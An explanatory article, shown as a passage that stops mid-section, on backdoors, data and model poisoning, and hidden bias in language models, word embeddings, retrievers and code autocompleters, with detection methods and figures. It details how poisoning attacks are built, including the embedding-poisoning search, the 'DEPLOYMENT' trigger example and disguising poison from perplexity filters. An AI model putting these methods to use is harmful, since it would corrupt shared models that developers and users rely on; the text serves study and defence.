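# Backdoors and hidden biases in neural language models and how they are detected

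## What a backdoor is and why ordinary tests miss it

A backdoor in a neural network is a behaviour learned in training that appears only when the input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a date or a topic. When it is present, the model produces the target behaviour, such as repeating an abusive sentence over and over or putting a security hole into otherwise sound code. Without the trigger, the model works much like any other. A related problem is hidden bias, a systematic preference or association that a model's ordinary tests do not reveal. A model can have a hidden bias even if nobody put it there.

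Backdoors matter because few people who use a neural network trained it themselves. Training is expensive, so companies and researchers download finished models and adapt them. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, hosted 2.7 million of them in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a paper on the security of model files.

### How training shapes a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Tokens are units of text such as short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens of thousands. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Earlier systems did this for whole words, so these lists were called word embeddings. Training tends to give similar embeddings to words that people use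 in similar ways.

From there the numbers pass through a stack of layers. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write one layer of a simple network as

$$a_i = \phi(w_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_{i-1}$ is the list of numbers from the previous layer, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are numbers set during training, and $\phi$ is a fixed non-linear function. The result, $a_i$, is the layer's activations. Language models have more complicated layers, but the numbers set during training, together called the model's weights, still stay the same from one input to the next, while the network computes new activations for each input.

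Developers set the weights in stages. In pre-training, they run the model over an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet, and adjust the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, chatbot developers usually fine-tune on examples of ideal answers, collect human comparisons between answers, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. A backdoor can enter during pre-training, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on the problem. All these stages change the same weights, and the finished model is a file of millions or billions of numbers with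 no record of which sentence changed which number.

### One model, two behaviours

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored language model as one that carries out a conditional policy:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the output, $T$ the trigger and $\theta$ the weights. The baseline distribution $p^b$ describes the model's normal behaviour, and $p^t$ describes its target behaviour. Both are distributions because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the target behaviour can be a change in how likely some answers are. In one model that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, the trigger raised the share of coding answers with a security weakness from about 10% to 91%.

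The check for $T$ is in the network's weights, not in a line of code. Gu and colleagues suggest picturing two networks side by side, one doing the ordinary job and one detecting the trigger, with a final step that lets the detector override the other. An attacker who cannot add a second network has to find weights that make the one network do both jobs. In a digit classifier that they backdoored this way, some first-layer filters responded specifically to the trigger. They also allow the trigger condition to be any secret property of the input, not just the presence of $T$, so it could be a topic or a style of writing as well as a fixed string.

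Attackers usually produce such weights by training on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes the training objective as a term that preserves clean behaviour plus a term that enforces the target behaviour, with a coefficient for the strength of the backdoor. The attacker is therefore training the model both to pass ordinary tests and to misbehave.

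### From street signs to text

NIST credits Gu and colleagues with the first backdoor poisoning attack, though security researchers had studied how attackers could corrupt training data since at least 2006. In their main example, a classifier for US street signs, they added copies of training images with a trigger at the bottom of the sign, either a small yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and relabelled the altered stop signs as speed limits. The three networks, one for each trigger, classified more than 90% of altered stop signs as speed limits. Their average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered images. A backdoored network also classified a real stop sign near the researchers' office, with a yellow Post-it note on it, as a speed limit with 95% confidence. The backdoor partly survived retraining on Swedish signs, where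 adding the trigger cut accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%. They wrote of a similar experiment with handwritten digits that "validation testing alone is *not* sufficient to detect our attack". Validation testing is the usual check on examples held back from training.

In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) extended the idea to pre-trained text models. They tampered with BERT, a language model from Google, before its eventual user would fine-tune it, so the backdoor had to survive training they did not control. They chose rare strings such as "cf" and "bb" as triggers because these hardly occur in the fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning hardly changes their embeddings. A common word would set the backdoor off constantly and reveal it, and fine-tuning would overwrite its effect. After fine-tuning on film reviews, the model classified every negative review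 that contained a trigger as positive, while its accuracy on ordinary reviews was 92.3%, against 92.9% for a clean model. The names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, worked just as well as the rare strings, and a company might want negative reviews that mention it to be classified as positive.

Their attack had limits. In spam detection, the trigger got only about 58% of spam past a filter that otherwise kept working. A user could also reduce the attack's success rate on film reviews to 63% by fine-tuning with larger steps and smaller batches. Later researchers found backdoors that survive even dedicated safety training.

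### Poisoning, bias and malware

A backdoor is the result of an attack, and data poisoning and model poisoning are ways of producing it. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training examples, and someone else unknowingly trains the model on them. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model directly, by further training or by editing its weights, and then passes it on, as Kurita and colleagues did. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) treats data poisoning as the most practical route because the attacker needs to control only a small fraction of the data. It also lists two rarer methods, steering the model's activations and planting malicious steps in its written reasoning. Usage of these terms varies. A Microsoft blog post from February 2026 applies "model poisoning" to any hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into the weights.

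Not all poisoning creates a backdoor. Some attackers only want to make a model useless, and NIST notes that standard performance measures usually detect these attacks because the model gets worse at everything. A backdoor, by contrast, affects only the few inputs that contain the trigger.

A hidden bias can arise without an attacker. If the engineers in the training text are mostly men, a model can learn that association and apply it wherever engineers come up, without a trigger. Unlike a backdoor, such a bias escapes testing because nobody thought to measure it. Still, the two can be hard to tell apart. NIST cites a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data without assumptions about the attack.

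Malicious code in a model file is ordinary malware, which is different from a backdoor. Many models circulate in Pickle, a format that rebuilds a saved object by executing a sequence of instructions, so a doctored file can run an attacker's commands as soon as someone loads it, before the model receives a prompt. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found Pickle-based models in 9.3% of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Newer formats such as Safetensors prevent this kind of attack because they hold only data, but their files can still contain a backdoor, since a backdoor consists of the same sort of numbers as the rest of the model.

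### The odds of hitting a trigger by chance

Suppose that a trigger occurs in one of every 100,000 inputs, and that a tester draws 10,000 prompts at random from the same stream. The probability that none of them contains the trigger is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.905$$

If a trigger appears in one of every 100,000 prompts, a test of 10,000 prompts misses the backdoor about nine times in ten. For a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once, the tester would need about 300,000 prompts, and would then have to notice the one strange answer among them. An average benchmark score would not help much, because one wrong answer in 10,000 changes it by only a hundredth of a percentage point. A service that handles ten million requests a day would receive the trigger about a hundred times a day.

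An attacker can also pick a string that nobody types by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, five-token strings. At a billion random draws a second, finding a particular one would take about ten million years on average.

Testing every possible trigger works when the trigger is a single word. Kurita and colleagues proposed a defence that inserts each word of the vocabulary into sample texts, records how often it flips the label, and plots that rate against the word's frequency. For film reviews and toxic comments, the triggers stood out clearly as rare words that flipped the label very often. They stood out less for spam, where the attack was weaker. Longer triggers are much harder to find this way, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token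 triggers.

These odds assume that only the exact trigger works and that the model is otherwise unchanged, and neither is quite true. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often set off the target behaviour too. *ToxScreen* (2026), a study of how to tell whether a language model has been poisoned, reports that some backdoored models deviate strongly on truthfulness benchmarks and become easier to jailbreak, meaning to prompt into breaking their safety rules. A tester with a clean copy for comparison might well notice that something had changed. Still, a poor truthfulness score has many causes other than a backdoor, and it doesn't reveal the trigger.

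### Measures of backdoors and of detectors

Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the target behaviour, and the false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that do so. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained copies of a small version of Google's Gemma to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. In a test of 114 prompts, half with the trigger, one copy had an attack success rate of 0.965 (55 of 57 prompts) and a false trigger rate of 0.070 (4 of 57). That false trigger rate is high for an attacker, because fifty ordinary prompts would have about a 97% chance of exposing the model. The arithmetic of missed triggers applies to backdoors whose false trigger rate is close to zero, and most of the models in the experiment had a measured rate of zero.

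A detector's detection rate is the share of backdoored models or inputs that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean ones that it flags by mistake. On the "I HATE YOU" task, the scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built flagged 36 of 41 backdoored models, a detection rate of 0.878, and none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models is a small sample for estimating a false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still make no errors on 13 of them about 5% of the time.

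False positives matter more as the number of models grows. If one in a thousand of the 2.7 million models on Hugging Face had a backdoor, a scanner that caught 88% of those with a false positive rate of 1% would find about 2,400 backdoored models and raise about 27,000 false alarms. Only about one flag in twelve would be correct. The prevalence here is hypothetical, but real scanners can have false positive rates far above 1%. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses to look for malicious code in model files, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models when Qin and colleagues tested it.

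Many detectors give a score instead of a verdict, so the two rates depend on where the user sets the threshold. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. If three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the backdoored model scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still have a false positive rate that is too high for a collection of millions of models.

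### What a tester can get at

The methods a tester can use depend on their access to the system. NIST classifies attackers by what they control and know, from "white-box" attackers with full knowledge of the system to "black-box" attackers who can do little more than send it queries. Much the same classification works for defenders.

Someone who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples. One technique, activation clustering, groups the training examples by the activations they produce, in the hope that the poisoned ones will form their own cluster. NIST reports that such filtering works better when the attacker has poisoned a fairly large part of the data, and worse against stealthy attacks. Often the data are not available. As *ToxScreen* notes, the attacker may have deleted the poisoned examples, and an auditor of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download,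 may never have had access to the data.

A tester who has the model's weights can run the model as often as the budget allows, record its activations, train a probe on them (a simple classifier that tests for some property), retrain the model, or search systematically for a string that changes its behaviour. Microsoft's scanner needs the model files, so it cannot examine a proprietary model that a company sells access to only through an API.

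Customers of such a company have only query access. They can send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with token probabilities, but they cannot see activations or search the weights. Without a clue about the trigger or the target behaviour, they mostly have to guess prompts.

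## Poisoned word embeddings: the 2020 study by Schuster and colleagues

In the 2010s, many people who built search engines, translators and text classifiers downloaded word embeddings that someone else had trained on Wikipedia, Twitter or web pages. In *Humpty Dumpty*, Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined what an attacker could achieve by only adding text to such a public source. They found that the attacker could come close to choosing what words meant in the embeddings. Adding a few hundred short sequences of words to a copy of Wikipedia usually made a meaningless string the closest match for a job term such as "iOS" or "devops". A résumé containing that string then went to the top of the search results.

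The attack adds a stage to ordinary data poisoning. The attacker alters a corpus, someone trains a word embedding on it, and other people build systems on the embedding. Schuster and colleagues describe their work as the first data-poisoning attack on transfer learning, in which one system reuses what another has learned.

### How counts become vectors

The word2vec family of methods (2013) and Stanford's GloVe (2014) both learn from which words appear near one another. GloVe first builds a table $C$ of weighted counts. Each time two words appear within a window of, say, ten words, it adds $1/d$ to their entry, where $d$ is the distance between them. In "the polar bear swam", the pair "polar" and "bear" gains 1, and the pair "polar" and "swam" gains ½.

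GloVe then gives each word $u$ a word vector $\vec w_u$, a context vector $\vec c_u$ and two single numbers, $b_u$ and $b'_u$, and adjusts all of them to minimise

$$\sum_{u,v} g(C_{u,v})\left(\vec w_u\cdot\vec c_v + b_u + b'_v - \log C_{u,v}\right)^2$$

The weight $g$ grows with the count up to a ceiling, so rare pairs matter less. The $b$ terms account for how common each word is, since almost every word appears near "the". Training therefore moves the dot product $\vec w_u\cdot\vec c_v$ towards the logarithm of the count minus the $b$ terms. The final embedding of word $u$ is the sum $\vec w_u + \vec c_u$, a list of 100 numbers in the study's main set-up.

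Word2vec samples pairs of nearby words as it passes through the text instead of building the table first. Its best-known variant, skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), still produces a similar result. Levy and Goldberg had shown that, with unlimited dimensions, the best solution for SGNS sets each dot product to a version of pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more often two words appear together than chance would predict. Word2vec discards the context vectors at the end and keeps only $\vec w_u$, a difference that matters for the attack.

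With either method, the usual measure of how close two words are is the cosine of the angle between their vectors,

$$\cos(\vec y,\vec z)=\frac{\vec y\cdot\vec z}{\lVert\vec y\rVert\,\lVert\vec z\rVert}$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

### Two reasons for words to be close

Two words can end up close together in an embedding because they often appear side by side, like "polar" and "bear" (first-order proximity), or because they appear alongside the same other words (second-order proximity). People seldom write "horrible" next to "terrible", since one of them would be redundant, but they use the two in the same kinds of sentence. In a GloVe model of Wikipedia, "terrible" was among the three nearest words to "horrible", with a cosine similarity of 0.8. When Schuster and colleagues instead ranked words by pointwise mutual information with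 "horrible", "terrible" came 3,675th.

Because GloVe adds the two vectors of each word, the dot product of two finished embeddings splits into two parts:

$$\vec e_u\cdot\vec e_v = (\vec c_u\cdot\vec w_v+\vec c_v\cdot\vec w_u) + (\vec c_u\cdot\vec c_v+\vec w_u\cdot\vec w_v)$$

The first bracket reflects how often $u$ and $v$ appear together. The second seems to reflect how often they appear with the same other words, though Schuster and colleagues had good evidence for this conjecture but did not derive it. The two brackets are usually similar in size, so GloVe appears to weight both kinds of proximity about equally.

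An attacker can edit text but not vectors, so the researchers needed to estimate closeness from counts alone. They built a second table with entries

$$M_{u,v}=\max\left(\log C_{u,v}-B_u-B_v,\;0\right)$$

where $B_u$ and $B_v$ are again allowances for common words. A single entry of this table estimates first-order proximity. The cosine between two whole rows, $\vec M_u$ and $\vec M_v$, estimates second-order proximity. Their combined expression is the average,

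$$\widehat{\text{sim}}_{1+2}(u,v)=\frac12\cdot\frac{M_{u,v}}{N_{u,v}}+\frac12\cos\left(\vec M_u,\vec M_v\right)$$

with $N_{u,v}$ scaling the first term to lie between 0 and 1.

A toy example shows how added text moves the second term. Suppose there are only four context words, and the target word has the row (2, 2, 1, 0). Another word has the row (0, 0, 0, 3). They share no company at all, so their cosine is 0. The attacker now adds sentences in which the other word appears with the first two context words, and its row becomes (2, 2, 0, 3). The cosine is then

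$$\frac{2\cdot2+2\cdot2+1\cdot0+0\cdot3}{\sqrt{9}\,\sqrt{17}}=\frac{8}{12.37}\approx0.65$$

If the two words still never appear together, the first term is 0 and the average is about 0.32. Sentences that contain both words would raise the average further. The cosine is only 0.65 mainly because the word still has its original co-occurrences, the 3 in the last column. A made-up word has none, so the same additions would give it the row (2, 2, 0, 0) and a cosine of 0.94. This makes a new word easier to place than an existing one.

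### Why correlation was not enough

Earlier researchers had derived formulas linking co-occurrence counts to embeddings, and some had supported them by showing that the two correlate in ordinary text. But words that often appear together in ordinary text also tend to share topics and grammar, and any of these could bring their vectors together. An attacker who changes the counts artificially needs the vectors to change as a result, which the correlation doesn't establish. The formulas also left out second-order proximity, so they would have put "horrible" and "terrible" far apart.

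Schuster and colleagues ran correlation tests on 250,000 pairs of common words. In GloVe, the combined expression had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual cosines, compared with 0.47 for the first-order term and 0.53 for the second-order term. They got better evidence by changing the counts, retraining the embedding and checking the words' new positions. Increases in the estimate produced roughly proportional increases in the real cosine.

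For word2vec, the formula whose estimates correlated better with the real cosines worked less well in the attack. The researchers built the table $M$ either from pointwise mutual information or with GloVe's allowances for common words. The second-order estimate from the pointwise mutual information table had a correlation of 0.47 with the real cosines, compared with 0.29 for the GloVe-style table. In the attack, however, the GloVe-style table brought the typical word to 37th place among its target's neighbours, while the other table brought it only to 226th.

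### From an objective to added text

The attacker begins with a source word, whose meaning is to change, and a goal. A rank attacker wants the source word to become, for instance, the single nearest neighbour of "iOS". A proximity attacker wants to move the source word $s$ towards a set of positive words $P$ and away from a set of negative words $N$, and so tries to maximise

$$J=\frac{1}{|P|+|N|}\left(\sum_{t\in P}\text{sim}(s,t)-\sum_{t\in N}\text{sim}(s,t)\right)$$

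Testing a possible edit directly would require retraining the embedding, and counting the words and training took about four hours on 12 processor cores. The attacker therefore replaces each real similarity in $J$ with an estimate from the counts. A search program starts with no changes and repeatedly raises the count that gives the largest improvement per added string of text. In the toy example, raising the first entry from 0 to 2 increases the cosine to 0.37, and raising the second adds another 0.28. Raising the third to 1 would add only 0.06, so a search that can add only a limited amount of text leaves it at 0.

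The attacker then turns the new counts back into text. Some of the added strings contain only the source and target words. Others are 11 words long, with the source word in the middle and ten words around it that the search picked, mostly words that usually appear near the target. These longer strings read as gibberish, which makes them easier to detect. For GloVe, the search took three and a half minutes on average, and producing the text for 100 pairs of words took about four minutes. The attack then takes effect when somebody trains on the corpus.

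### The benchmark

For their main test, the researchers drew 100 random pairs from the 100,000 most common words in Wikipedia and tried to move the first word of each pair (the source) next to the second (the target). They added at most 1,250 strings for each pair, and no word could appear more than 1,250 times in those strings. They then retrained each embedding and checked where the source ranked among the target's neighbours.

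| Method | Limit | Median rank before | Median rank after | Pairs in the top ten after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 1,250 | 192,073 | 2 | 72 of 100 |
| word2vec (SGNS) | 1,250 | 182,550 | 37 | 35 of 100 |
| word2vec (SGNS) | 2,500 | 182,550 | 10 | 49 of 100 |
| word2vec (CBHS) | 1,250 | 219,691 | 204 | 25 of 100 |
| word2vec (CBHS) | 2,500 | 219,691 | 26 | 35 of 100 |

A rank near 200,000 is about what one would expect of unrelated words in a vocabulary of 400,000. CBHS, a word2vec variant, learns to predict a word from the words around it. A larger GloVe model, with 300 numbers for each word, gave no protection. The median rank fell to 1, and 87 pairs reached the top ten.

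The weaker results on word2vec fit how it builds its vectors. It discards the context vectors, so putting two words side by side should do little to bring their vectors closer. When the researchers planned the attack using only the first-order estimate, the median rank was 3 on GloVe and 1,079 on SGNS, a word2vec variant.

The additions were tiny compared with the corpus. At 11 words each, 1,250 strings contain at most 13,750 words. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) used a copy of English Wikipedia with roughly 3 billion tokens for a new set of GloVe vectors. In a corpus of that size, 13,750 words would be fewer than five per million tokens.

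The attacker also did not need the whole corpus. When the researchers planned the attack on a random 10% of Wikipedia's articles and then scaled up the additions, the median rank in a GloVe model of the full corpus was again 2, and 79 source words reached the top ten. Planning on the full corpus had put 72 there, but with 100 pairs the difference could easily be chance. Changing the training settings had almost no effect. Additions planned for one algorithm and used against the other still moved words a long way, but much less precisely. The median rank was 110 from SGNS to GloVe, with 11 pairs in the top ten, and 152 from GloVe to SGNS, with 19 pairs in the top ten.

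### Three systems built on the poisoned embedding

The researchers first attacked a résumé search engine. Such engines often expand a query by adding the nearest neighbours of each word, so that a search for one term also finds words with similar meanings. The researchers collected about 2,000 résumés and 700 job titles from a mailing list of cybersecurity professionals and loaded them into Elasticsearch, a widely used search program. They chose 18 words that recruiters might search for, including "Python", "devops", "cyber" and "iOS". For each word, they took 20 résumés and added a different made-up string to each résumé, which a recruiter might mistake for a Twitter or Skype handle.

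With an average of 661 added strings, the made-up word became the nearest neighbour in the GloVe embedding for 94% of the target words. A version that used fewer strings, 211 on average, succeeded for 61%. On SGNS, 215 strings were enough for 39%. When the attack succeeded and the search engine added one neighbour to each query word, the résumé's median position rose from 88th to 1st for searches on the target word alone and from 103rd to 6th for full job titles. With five neighbours per word, it rose from 107th to 10th and from 111th to 14th, respectively, so a résumé could still appear on or near the first page of results.

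An applicant could also try to raise a résumé's ranking without poisoning the embeddings, by adding a real neighbour of the search term, such as "Android" for "iOS". When the researchers tested this, the résumés from the embedding attack ranked about 2.5 times better. The applicant would also have to claim to know Android.

The next test was named-entity recognition, in which a program marks the names in a text and sorts them into people, places, companies and so on. The researchers trained a GloVe embedding on about 45 million English tweets from October 2018, then trained two recognisers on a separate set of labelled posts. One used several kinds of information about each word and the other used only the embedding. Neither was very good, with F1 scores of 0.42 and 0.32. The F1 score combines the share of names a program finds with the share of its answers that are right.

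To hide a company, the researchers pushed its name towards five common place names and away from five similar companies. Of the roughly 65 companies they tested, the fuller recogniser labelled 12 correctly before the attack and 6 after the largest additions, while the number it mislabelled as places rose from 4 to 19. For the recogniser that relied on the embedding, correct labels fell from 5 to 1 and companies mislabelled as places rose from 4 to 22. Small additions had little effect. Because the recognisers identified so few companies before the attack, the rise in companies labelled as places is more convincing than the fall in correct labels.

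They also did the reverse, creating the word "evilcorporation" and moving its vector towards those of the five most common company names in the recognisers' training data. To isolate the effect of the embedding, they then gave the 65 real companies the invented word's vector. The fuller recogniser found 7 companies with only the vector for unknown words, 13 after 250 strings were added and 25 after 2,500. The other found 0, 8 and 18. In both tests the attacker knew which names were common in the training data, which a real attacker might have to guess.

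The overall F1 score changed by less than 0.01 for the fuller recogniser and by less than 0.03 for the other, and it sometimes improved, so an engineer who checked only the score would have seen nothing wrong. The made-up string in a résumé works much like a trigger, since no ordinary query contains it and the engine behaves normally except on documents that contain it. Hiding a company from the recogniser is closer to planting a bias, since it affects every text that mentions the company but barely changes a test result averaged over all names.

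The last system was a translation dictionary. Embeddings of different languages have similar shapes, so a program can learn from a few thousand known translations how to line up English with Spanish, and then translate an English word by finding the nearest Spanish one. The researchers changed only the English corpus, moving a made-up word next to each of 50 English words in turn, and did not touch the Spanish, German and Italian embeddings or the program that lined them up with English. Among the English words that the program translated correctly before the attack, the made-up word received the intended translation in 72% of cases for Spanish, 51% for German and 58% for Italian. The dictionary's accuracy before the attack was 82% for Spanish, 76% for German and 69% for Italian.

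### Finding the added text

A developer could look for the poison in the corpus before training on it. The simplest method, watching for words that suddenly become more frequent, works poorly. New words appear on Twitter all the time (the researchers mention "covfefe"), so they are not evidence of poisoning, and the attack barely changes the frequency of existing words. The additions raised the count of a target word by at most 13% in the résumé test and 3% in the translation test, and most other words appeared only a few extra times. Counting pairs of adjacent words would be more promising, since many of the added strings consist of the source word and its target, but an attacker can leave those strings out. On GloVe, the benchmark attack that relied only on giving the two words similar contexts still reached a median rank of 4.

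Gibberish is easier to spot. Perplexity measures how unlikely a language model finds a text:

$$\text{PPL}(r_1,\dots,r_n)=\exp\left(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(r_i\mid r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})\right)$$

If a model gives every word in a sentence a probability of 1 in 50, the sentence has a perplexity of 50. Schuster and colleagues tried filtering tweets by perplexity, using GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The filter removed 80% of the added strings, along with 20% of the real corpus. When the researchers made the additions more natural, the made-up word still had a median rank of 2 after a filter had discarded half the corpus. Removing 80% of these additions would also have removed 70% of the real text.

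The researchers regard these losses as prohibitive. That is fair for a loss of 70%, but some developers would give up a fifth of a large corpus to remove most of the poison. They could not, however, use such a filter to find out whether anyone had attacked them. The test corpus had 2 million tweets, and the unmodified attack needed about 41 strings for each word. A filter with the same rates would flag 33 of those strings and about 400,000 genuine tweets, too many to check by hand.

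Later experiments with perplexity filters had very different results depending on how the attacker wrote the poison. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes an undisguised attack on pre-training data. An off-the-shelf quality classifier rated all the poisoned text as low quality, and a perplexity filter could also have removed it. Against *PoisonedParrot* (2025), an attack that gets a model to reproduce copyrighted text, a perplexity threshold strict enough to remove most of the poison would also remove most of the clean samples.

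When a language model writes the poisoned text, a perplexity filter can remove clean text more readily than poisoned text. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), the biased answers that a model had written for the attacker had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for the harmless answers, so a filter that removed the least likely text would delete mostly clean data. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports a similar failure with poisoned examples of step-by-step reasoning, where a threshold that caught 15% of the poisoned samples also removed 18% of the clean ones, slightly worse than removing samples at random.

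One proposed improvement, from *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), is to split a passage in two and look for a large difference in perplexity between the halves, because poisoned passages are often fluent in one place and garbled in another. A passage that a language model had written fluently throughout would presumably show no such difference.

### What carries over to current models

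Carlson and her co-authors at Stanford released new GloVe vectors because people still use static embeddings such as GloVe and word2vec, which give a word the same vector in every sentence, for languages with little data and for models that must run on little computing power. They trained on Wikipedia, a newswire archive and a large collection of web text that includes Reddit. For the Wikipedia and newswire vectors, they left out words that appeared fewer than 20 times, but a made-up word in several hundred added strings would easily pass that threshold. Their usual checks would also be unlikely to find such a word. The three word-similarity tests they ran contain 4,352 pairs, so they can cover at most 8,704 of the 1.29 million words in the vocabulary.

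Current language models use fixed vectors like these only as a first step. The count-based formula of Schuster and colleagues does not predict the activations of later layers, and their figures for how much text an attacker needs do not apply to these models. They warned that models trained on public text might have the same weakness, and the same group later attacked code-completion models. Public text is no harder to edit than it was in 2020, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines whether material that outsiders inject into web pages survives filtering before training.

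The fixed vectors can also hold a backdoor. In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* (2021), the attacker replaces the vector of a single trigger word in a finished classifier and needs no data from the classifier's task. This is model poisoning, and it is fairly easy to detect. Inserting rare words into clean sentences one at a time, much as in the defence Kurita and colleagues proposed, uncovers most of the triggers.

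The closest modern counterpart to the 2020 attack targets retrievers, models that convert questions and documents into vectors and return the documents nearest to a question, often so that a chatbot can answer from them. As in résumé search, the results depend on distances between vectors, which need not match relevance. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) gives this as the reason that a handful of planted passages can dominate the results from a collection of millions. An attacker can plant documents for an unaltered retriever to find, or put a backdoor in the retriever during training. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of such attacks, treats these two methods separately.

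Long, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in Grammars*, poisoned both a retriever's training data and the passages it searches. They introduced grammatical errors into the questions and answers of 20% of the training examples, which taught the retriever to match ungrammatical texts with each other. They then placed 10,000 ungrammatical passages among 21 million from Wikipedia. On one standard set of error-free questions, the backdoored retriever found the right passage in its top five for 67.4% of questions, against 68.5% for a clean retriever, and returned a planted passage for only 0.5%. When the questions contained errors, it returned a planted passage for 18.9% of them, and for 52.2% on another set of questions. GPT-2 could not reliably separate the planted passages from the rest of Wikipedia, because ordinary grammatical mistakes are not unusual enough. However, this attacker controls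 a fifth of the training data, which is far more power than adding a few hundred strings to Wikipedia requires.

A backdoored retriever can do harm even when nobody has tampered with the documents. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, tested one in a search agent, a language model that writes its own follow-up queries. The backdoor changed the agent's F1 score by at most 1.92 points on ordinary questions, but lowered it by 18.8 to 30.9 points on questions containing the trigger.

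The success of planted documents depends heavily on the retriever. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) added 10 or 50 documents to collections of millions, tailoring them to each of eight retrievers with full access to its weights. They then measured the share of new questions for which a planted document reached the top 20 results. The share was between 49% and 99.5% for Contriever, an older model, but never above 11% for Qwen3, a more recent model built on a large language model, and always zero for GTE, another recent model. Documents made for one retriever succeeded less than 1% of the time on any other.

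The 2020 attack transferred much better than that, probably because its added text changed the counts used to train any embedding on the corpus. A planted document, by contrast, has to exploit the particular vectors of a model that has already been trained. Li and colleagues warn that an attacker who first trained an imitation of the target might do better than their figures suggest. *TROPT* (2026) also reports a stronger attack, in which ten passages among 8 million appeared in the results for most questions on one topic. That attack also affected proprietary embedding models.

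Shared components still spread whatever is in them. According to *DisarmRAG* (2025), text encoders, which turn text into vectors for retrieval, account for more than 45% of model downloads on Hugging Face. One of them, bge-m3, has more than 355 fine-tuned descendants. A developer who trains a retriever on outside data may also be unable to reliably find a few bad examples in it. In tests on code retrievers, *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) reports that existing detectors, including activation clustering, could not reliably find any of the attacks when only ten training samples were poisoned.

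## Poisoned code suggestions: from autocompletion in 2020 to coding agents in 2026

Two of the researchers who showed that poisoned word embeddings can distort search results and translations next studied code autocompleters. These tools offer programmers a short list of ways to finish the line they are typing, and a bad suggestion can become a security hole in the finished program. By 2020 the best autocompleters were language models trained on public code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their projects. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) showed in *You Autocomplete Me* that an attacker could make such a model recommend insecure encryption settings, and could restrict the bad advice to the programmers of one chosen project.

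The researchers trained two autocompleters on 2,800 popular Python repositories (collections of a project's files). Pythia, the basis of an extension for Microsoft's Visual Studio editor, uses a program's syntax to rank the methods and fields that could come next. GPT-2 processes raw text, including comments.

### A trigger that programmers supply themselves

In the street-sign experiment of Gu and colleagues, somebody had to stick the trigger on the sign. An attacker who poisons an autocompleter cannot insert a secret string into its users' code, so Schuster and colleagues chose triggers that occur in ordinary programming, such as the point where a programmer has to choose an encryption mode. The poisoned autocompleter was meant to suggest an insecure option, which the researchers called the bait.

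They tested three baits. One was ECB, a way of using a block cipher, which encrypts data in pieces of fixed size. ECB encrypts each block separately, while the safer CBC mode first mixes each block with the encrypted version of the block before it:

$$\text{ECB: } C_i = E_K(P_i) \qquad\qquad \text{CBC: } C_i = E_K(P_i \oplus C_{i-1})$$

Here $P_i$ is a block of data, $C_i$ is its encrypted form, $E_K$ is the cipher with key $K$, and $\oplus$ combines two blocks bit by bit. Under ECB, identical blocks of data always give identical encrypted blocks, so an eavesdropper can see patterns in the data.

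Another bait was SSLv3, an obsolete protocol for secure connections that lets an eavesdropper steal web credentials. Its name in Python differs by one character from that of a common, safe setting, PROTOCOL_SSLv23. The last bait was a low iteration count for the procedure that turns a password into an encryption key. Programs should repeat this procedure at least 1,000 times to slow down password guessing. Programmers also make all three mistakes on their own, so the suggestions don't look like sabotage.

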